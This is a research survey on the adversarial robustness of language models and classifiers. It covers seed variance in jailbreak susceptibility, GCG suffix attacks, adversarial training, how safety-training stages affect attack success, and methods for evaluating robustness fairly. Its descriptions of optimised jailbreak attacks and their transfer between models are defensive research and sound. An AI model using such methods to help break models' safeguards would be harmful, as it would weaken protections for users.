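Training a language model takes so much compute that researchers rarely repeat it from several random initialisations. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that pretraining takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this is about 2 × 10²² operations. Most studies therefore compare existing models from different families, models of different sizes, or checkpoints saved at different points in training.

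### Repeated pretraining runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of random initialisation in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used models with one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds each. They gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They then sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

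The table shows how closely these rates agreed from prompt to prompt, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers.

| What two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the seed | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed affected which attack prompts worked much more than changing the dataset used after pretraining. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

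The seed set the order of the training data as well as the starting weights, so the starting weights may not be the only cause of these differences. Chang and colleagues then pretrained one model twice more with the same starting weights and data order. The two new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models with different seeds did. The two reruns differed only because of GPU nondeterminism, the tiny variations in arithmetic when a graphics processor repeats a calculation. Pretraining seems to amplify these variations until they matter almost as much as a new seed, so models with the same starting weights can still have different weaknesses.

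The correlations describe which prompts break a model, but robust accuracy depends on how often prompts break it. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of safety training for 19%. The pretraining run's share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 16% to 59%, and it combines the effects of starting weights, data order and GPU nondeterminism. All the prompts came from fixed collections, which can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find, as Nasr and colleagues showed for defences.

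Successful attacks still transferred well. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and tried them on a second model trained on the same data but with a different pretraining seed. The prompts broke the second model only about 7% less often.

Varying the seed takes much less compute after pretraining, although every run then starts from the same pretrained weights. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), repeating the same fine-tuning recipe with a second seed changed attack success by an average of 1.1 percentage points across 13 kinds of attack. *DACE* (2026) covers two methods that train a seven-billion-parameter model alongside an attacking model. Across three seeds, the standard deviations of attack success on four tests were between 0.13 and 1.55 points.

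The spread between seeds can be larger. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose harmfulness score after four epochs of fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. This was the most extreme case, and random sampling of the answers contributed to the difference.

### Model size and further adversarial training

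Howe and colleagues studied ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers by fine-tuning them for three epochs on 20,000 examples. There were six tasks:

- recognising spam
- recognising positive film reviews
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
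- checking whether two passwords match
- comparing the lengths of two words

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the input and uses gradients to choose them. Its success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack.

Size alone did not reliably make the classifiers more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and size made no apparent difference on word lengths. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. The trend was clearer in chat versions of Qwen2.5 tested on harmful requests, possibly because those versions had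 already had safety training.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

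These runs show no sign of robust overfitting, but they were short. The longest run had 60 rounds and used 60,000 training examples, counting repeats, the equivalent of three passes over the original 20,000. In Rice and colleagues' main experiment on images, robust accuracy peaked only after 100 epochs. The language models also trained on fresh attacks each round, so the results do not show what would happen after much longer adversarial training.

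Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds, but more computation, to reach the same robustness. The comparison by rounds may favour large models because the training attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over each schedule, and the smallest models trained for 60 rounds but the largest for only five. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against a 64-step attack, and the smallest against one of about 13 steps.

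The extra robustness carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token at a time. Larger models also kept most of it when the attacker inserted tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, but no model reliably kept its robustness when the tokens were at the beginning.

Smaller experiments give mixed evidence on training length. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a sentiment classifier's accuracy under attack tended to rise over 100 rounds of attack and retraining, ending above 48%. In a 20-round test, the number of epochs per round made no clear difference. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) compares one and two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. When the attacker inserted a sentence near the start of an email, the second epoch raised attack success against GPT-2 from 44% to 50% but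 lowered it against BERT from 53% to 38%.

### Attack and defence compute

Howe and colleagues also measured how attack success changes with the attacker's computing power. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent on the attack, their fitted curves have the form

**ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ × κᵃ**

where a and b depend on the model and task. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. For example, if a is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 10% of the time, doubling the compute raises this to about 13.6%.

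Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues. This suggestion extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested and assumes that the defender has trained against the right kind of attack.

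### Why family comparisons cannot isolate training length

All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparisons between them hold the data and the number of tokens constant. But the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 21,000 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. If the largest model is more robust, this could be because it has more parameters or because it trained on fewer tokens per parameter. With one pretraining run per size, an irregular result such as the one on spam could also be due to chance.

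The Qwen2.5 models being compared also differ in the number of tokens they were trained on. The developers have not published the figure for each model, but Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion for the smallest and 10.5 trillion for the others.

Qwen2.5 models saw at least 35 times as many tokens as Pythia models, and the two families also differ in data, architecture and later training. Howe and colleagues suspect that the huge pretraining dataset partly explains why size made less difference in Qwen2.5. Their experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of the kind of text, and larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's training text.

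### Stages and timing of safety training

Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids some of these problems. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program confirms are correct. The table shows attack success (%) on 200 harmful requests after at most ten attack steps.

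| Last training stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SFT | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| DPO | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| RLVR | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The model was most robust after SFT, and further training made it easier to attack. The gradient attack ran for only ten steps, whereas Howe and colleagues used up to 128, but the stages ranked in the same order under all three attacks. The stages differ in objective and data, so the decline after SFT could come from what the model learned rather than from the additional updates. Testing the effect of training length would require running SFT for longer.

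Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, fixed pretraining at 600 billion tokens for models with 1.7 billion parameters and varied when they introduced safety material. This material included example refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. One model received it from the start, others received it after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one was trained only on safe text.

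After the same instruction training, the models whose safety material began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining resisted optimised adversarial prompts better than the other two. They were more robust than the model trained on safety material from the start, although they received less of it because only 480 or 240 billion tokens of training remained. The order of training may therefore matter, but confirming this would require repeated pretraining runs, given how much Chang and colleagues' models varied between runs.

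### Longer pretraining and sensitive weights

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, varied pretraining length more directly. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. They call this reversal catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in the seven-billion-parameter version when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

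Checkpoints from one run also differ in their learning rate, which falls as training proceeds. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights, and the same amount did more damage to models that had trained longer. Among the models with added noise, longer pretraining improved prediction quality up to a point, then worsened it.

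Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave a similar pattern. Choosing the best rate for each new task did not always prevent performance from getting worse. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model fine-tuned on six tasks, longer pretraining eventually led to worse prediction of general web text for four tasks and worse performance on the task itself for two.

Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns strong patterns before weak ones, as Saxe and colleagues had shown. Let d be the number of inputs, γ the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, and σ the strength of the next pattern the network learns. Learning that pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

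**2dγ²σ − σ²**

The first term is the harm from having more learned structure for the noise to disrupt, and the second is the benefit of learning the pattern. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, learning any pattern weaker than 0.5 increases the loss overall. For a pattern of strength 0.2, the increase is at least 0.06.

Springer and colleagues measured sensitivity to changes in the weights, not the input, so their results bear only indirectly on adversarial robustness. For a linear unit with output w · x, changing the weights by e changes the output by e · x, while changing the input by δ changes it by w · δ. Doubling w therefore makes the unit twice as sensitive to changes in its input but no more sensitive to changes in its weights. In a deep network the two kinds of sensitivity could rise together, but they did not test this.

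Fahradyan and colleagues found that robustness to small embedding changes rose during pretraining across the Pythia checkpoints, which suggests that input sensitivity may even fall as pretraining continues. Longer pretraining could still affect vulnerability to jailbreaks if it changes how well safety training works, but Springer and colleagues measured general abilities, not whether models refuse harmful requests when attacked.

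No one seems to have published a comparison that isolates the effect of pretraining length. Researchers would need to train models of one size on different numbers of tokens from the same source, each with a complete learning-rate schedule and the same safety training, and then attack each model with prompts optimised separately for it. Springer and colleagues' small models meet the pretraining conditions, but they had no safety training and were not tested with adversarial prompts. There also seems to be no published experiment that varies the scale or scheme of the starting weights across several pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues' runs differ only in random draws from the same scheme.

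## How to test a claim about initialisation or training length

A fair test compares networks that differ only in initialisation or training length, using equally strong attacks on each. Both conditions are hard to meet because these differences also affect clean accuracy, logit size and how well a given attack works.

### Fix the claim and the threat model first

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a robustness claim without a threat model is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false. For an image classifier, a complete threat model could be that the attacker wants the model to predict any wrong class, knows all the trained weights, and can change each colour value by at most 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

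A claim about training length should also include the training step by which the effect is expected. No finite experiment can refute the claim that robustness eventually improves, because the improvement could always come later. A testable claim would be that robust accuracy rises by at least 5 points between steps 10,000 and 200,000.

The perturbation budget should allow differences between networks to show. Most ordinarily trained networks fall to nearly 0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, so two networks that differ at 1/255 could look identical at 8/255. Researchers can use pilot runs to find a suitable budget, such as one at which the standard network keeps about half its accuracy. They should then fix that budget before running the main experiment with new seeds.

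### Vary one factor and match the networks

To vary only the scale of the starting weights, researchers can draw one set of random weights per seed at the standard scale and multiply it by different constants, such as ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. Networks with the same seed then have starting weights that differ only in scale, and they should also see the training data in the same order.

The learning rate complicates this comparison, because a rate that suits the standard scale may not suit weights four times as large. One solution is to run the experiment twice, first with a shared rate and then with a rate tuned for each scale on clean validation accuracy. If a gap appears only with the shared rate, it comes from the combination of scale and learning rate.

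The cleanest comparison of training lengths uses separate runs of different lengths, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, as Springer and colleagues did with their small models. All runs should use the same set of training images.

An undertrained network can look robust. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer for every image in a balanced ten-class dataset. It is useless, but an attack changes none of its predictions, so its accuracy stays at 10% and it would score 100% on the consistency measure of Fahradyan and colleagues.

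Researchers should compare networks with similar clean accuracy and training loss. They can test each network when it first reaches a chosen training loss, then check that clean accuracy differs by no more than, say, one percentage point. The networks may reach that loss after different numbers of steps, so researchers should also compare them at equal steps. If a robustness gap at equal steps disappears at equal loss, the starting weights probably changed the speed of training rather than the solution it reaches.

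Clean accuracy is partly a result of the initialisation, so matching runs on it removes some of the initialisation's effect. The unmatched comparison is better for choosing a scheme in practice, while the matched one shows whether robustness differs for reasons other than how well the network has learned. If many runs fail to match, those that remain may be unrepresentative, so researchers should report how many they excluded.

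As training continues, clean accuracy can stay level while training loss keeps falling. Researchers testing the effect of training length can then match checkpoints on clean accuracy but not on loss, so they have to use an attack whose success doesn't depend on how large the logits have grown.

### Choose checkpoints on validation data

Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is 40% throughout training, but at epoch 80 it is measured as 55% because the attack works badly there. A researcher who keeps the checkpoint with the highest measured robustness will choose epoch 80, though it is no more robust than the others. Testing that checkpoint on new images with the same attack would overestimate its robustness again.

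Researchers should use one attack on validation inputs to choose the checkpoint, then report its accuracy under a stronger set of attacks on test inputs. Using separate inputs avoids overstating robustness when the chosen checkpoint scored well partly by chance. If ten checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is measured on a different sample of 1,000 inputs, the highest measured accuracy will be about 2.4 percentage points too high on average.

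### Tune the attack for every network

Using the same attack settings for every network, as Ennadir and colleagues did on MNIST, is not enough for a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues warn that some settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. It is fairer to spend the same effort on finding a strong attack for each network and each checkpoint:

1. Try several step sizes and losses on a few hundred validation inputs.
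2. Double the number of steps until this no longer lowers robust accuracy.
3. Repeat the attack from at least ten random starting points.
4. Run the strongest versions on the test inputs, and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.

Carlini and colleagues report that attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million steps. They add that few realistic attackers would have the compute for 100 steps but not 1,000.

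The fourth step can make a large difference. If one attack fools a network on inputs 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on inputs 4 to 8, robust accuracy is 50% under each attack but 20% under both together. Every network should face the same range of attacks, since a network that faces more of them will tend to score lower.

### Check for false robustness

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a new attack on networks already known to be vulnerable, including some that researchers have broken on purpose. A useful version here is to copy a trained network and multiply the copy's logits by 1,000. The copy is exactly as robust as the original, so if it appears more robust under the attack, the attack is unsuitable for comparing networks whose logits differ in size.

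Dividing each network's logits by its median margin, so that every network has a median margin of 1, can also reduce this problem in the main experiment. Researchers should also use a scale-invariant loss such as DLR and repeat part of the attack in 64-bit arithmetic to reduce rounding error. If these changes lower robust accuracy only for the later checkpoints, at least part of the apparent gain from longer training was false.

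Attacks that don't use gradients provide a further check, since they should succeed on very few inputs where the gradient attack fails. Unlike Square Attack, the Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class, so the size of the logits cannot affect it. It starts from an input that the network misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original input. Such attacks can require more than 100,000 queries per input, so a sample of 100 inputs may have to be enough.

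Researchers should also raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero, since an attack with no limit should always succeed. If accuracy levels off at 20%, the attack is failing on a fifth of the inputs, and it may also be missing adversarial examples at smaller budgets. The full curve of accuracy against budget also shows whether one initialisation is better at every budget or only at the one used for the headline result.

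On small networks, certificates can show which of two networks is more robust when attacks alone cannot. If network A has a certified accuracy of 62% and network B has an accuracy of 55% under attack, A is more robust on the tested inputs, because its robust accuracy is at least 62% and B's is at most 55%. Comparing only the certificates is not enough, because many methods give tighter bounds for networks with smaller weights and so could favour a smaller initialisation. Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates cover only the specific inputs tested, and that exact verification is often impractical even for networks of modest size.

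### Transfer attacks between checkpoints and seeds

If longer training makes an attack's gradients useless, perturbations computed on an earlier checkpoint may still fool the model. Researchers can save the perturbed inputs from each checkpoint and test them on all the others. Suppose they get the following accuracies.

| Perturbations designed on | Accuracy at epoch 50 (%) | Accuracy at epoch 500 (%) |
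|---|---|---|
| Epoch 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Epoch 500 | 50 | 60 |

When each checkpoint is attacked separately, robust accuracy appears to rise from 20% to 60%. But perturbations made against the earlier checkpoint reduce accuracy at epoch 500 to 35%, so the direct attack missed many adversarial examples and the measured gain falls from 40 points to 15. Starting a new attack on the later checkpoint from those perturbations may reduce its accuracy further.

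Carlini and colleagues recommend building transfer attacks on a substitute network as similar as possible to the target, and choosing perturbations that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. An earlier checkpoint from the same run is a natural substitute. Networks trained from other seeds or initialisation scales are less similar, but they can still expose gradient masking if their gradients are more useful than the target's.

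Transferred attacks should be used only alongside direct attacks, because a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness. They should also be run in both directions between initialisation schemes.

### Treat seeds as the units

If a network has a robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 test inputs, the standard error is

**√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points**

This is the uncertainty about how one trained network would do on new inputs. A claim about an initialisation scheme concerns all the networks that the scheme could produce, so its uncertainty depends on the spread between seeds. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, and each scheme has five seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

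**√(1²/5 + 1²/5) = 0.63 percentage points**

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors, or 1.5 points, in each direction. The experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. With 20 seeds per scheme, the interval would extend only 0.6 points each way.

Adding test inputs cannot replace adding seeds. Suppose researchers test five networks per scheme on 10,000 images and treat the results as 50,000 independent observations per scheme. They would calculate a standard error of 0.32 points for the difference between schemes, half the correct value. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points, the correct standard error would be 3.2 points, ten times their figure. With one network per scheme, they could measure only the gap between those two networks, even with a million images.

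All the networks should still be tested on the same inputs, so that a difficult input affects every scheme. If only one of two networks is correct under attack on 10% of 1,000 inputs, and they agree on the rest, the choice of inputs gives their difference in accuracy under attack a standard error of about 1.0 point. With separate samples, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

For training length, researchers should calculate the change between two checkpoints within each run and average the changes. Suppose five runs have a standard deviation of 3 points at each checkpoint, but their changes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average change is 0.22 points, whereas treating the checkpoints as unrelated networks would give 1.9. The same method works for comparing runs that start at different scales but share a seed.

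Ennadir and colleagues reported no error bars. The conference form they completed includes guidance that researchers should state which source of variation their error bars cover, such as initialisation.

### The limits of checklists

Carlini and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist, but they call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A defence could pass every item and still be ineffective, and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

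The appendix of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes a completed checklist. Its threat model entry lists features the defence lacks, such as a detector or a denoiser, instead of describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Other entries are more useful, including a transferred attack, a random search and an attack designed for that network. For a claim about initialisation, the useful evidence is the result of each check for each initialisation scheme, rather than a statement that someone ran the check.

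Releasing the trained weights lets other researchers attack the same networks without having to rebuild them. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as testing them. Researchers studying training length should also release the intermediate checkpoints and the seeds.

### Language models need a narrower question

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness research has become harder to evaluate since it moved to language models, because harmful output has no formal definition, the attacker can usually enter any text, and manual attacks still find weaknesses that automated searches miss. They note that even robustness to small, bounded perturbations remains largely unsolved.

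For research that aims at scientific understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined problems, such as jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix. A test of pretraining length could limit the attacker to 20 added tokens and count an attack as successful only if the model produces a specified string. This would give every checkpoint the same task and remove the need to judge harm, though it would not measure safety in real use.

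Harm is especially difficult to judge when training length varies. Suppose an early checkpoint responds to a dangerous request with nonsense. Rando and colleagues observe that many automated judges count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, which would make this checkpoint look vulnerable. A judge that requires useful instructions would make it look safe. Neither score shows whether the checkpoint would resist the attack if it were able to answer.

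### Testing whether smaller starting weights help

The graph networks of Ennadir and colleagues are well suited to testing whether a smaller initial variance helps, because each takes only about 1.2 seconds to train on an A100 graphics processor. Training 20 seeds at each of five scales, from ¼ to 4 times the standard deviation of Xavier initialisation, would take about two minutes, though running the attacks would take much longer.

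The attacker should edit the graph after training, with a separate attack for each network and a budget fixed in advance. The main measure should be robust accuracy, at equal steps and at equal training loss. If researchers decide beforehand that gaps below 2 points are too small to matter, they can interpret the results as follows.

| Result under the strongest attacks | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy rises by more than 2 points as the scale falls through the usual range, in matched networks | Confirms the claim for this setting |
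| The gap appears at equal steps but not at equal loss | The scale mainly changes the pace of training |
| Only networks that start well above the standard scale are less robust | Oversized weights do harm, but going below the standard scale does not help |
| The 95% interval for every gap lies between −2 and +2 points | Refutes a benefit large enough to matter |
| Networks with smaller starting weights are clearly less robust | Refutes the claim |

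A gap that isn't statistically significant would not refute the claim by itself. If the confidence interval is wide, the experiment might have too few seeds.

### Testing whether robustness arrives late

A test of delayed robustness could repeat Humayun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training of a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, using at least five seeds and 200,000 steps. The early checkpoint would be the first after which clean validation accuracy stays within one percentage point of its final value. Since robust accuracy can fluctuate, the late result should be an average over several checkpoints near the end of training, chosen in advance.

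Every checkpoint should be tested against the full set of attacks, including perturbations generated from earlier checkpoints. If the threshold is a rise of 5 points, the claim is confirmed for this setting when the entire 95% confidence interval for the average within-run change is above 5 points. If the changes across five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the average, so an average rise of 8 points would be enough.

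The claim is refuted for this setting if the whole interval lies below 5 points. This could happen even if ordinary PGD still shows a large rise, because the rise might disappear under the transferred or rescaled attacks. If the interval includes 5, the question remains open and more seeds are needed.

If this network did not become robust, other architectures might still do so late in training, as might this one after more than 200,000 steps. But one well-tested counterexample would be enough to refute a claim that deep networks always become robust late in training, provided that the claim specifies how long to wait.
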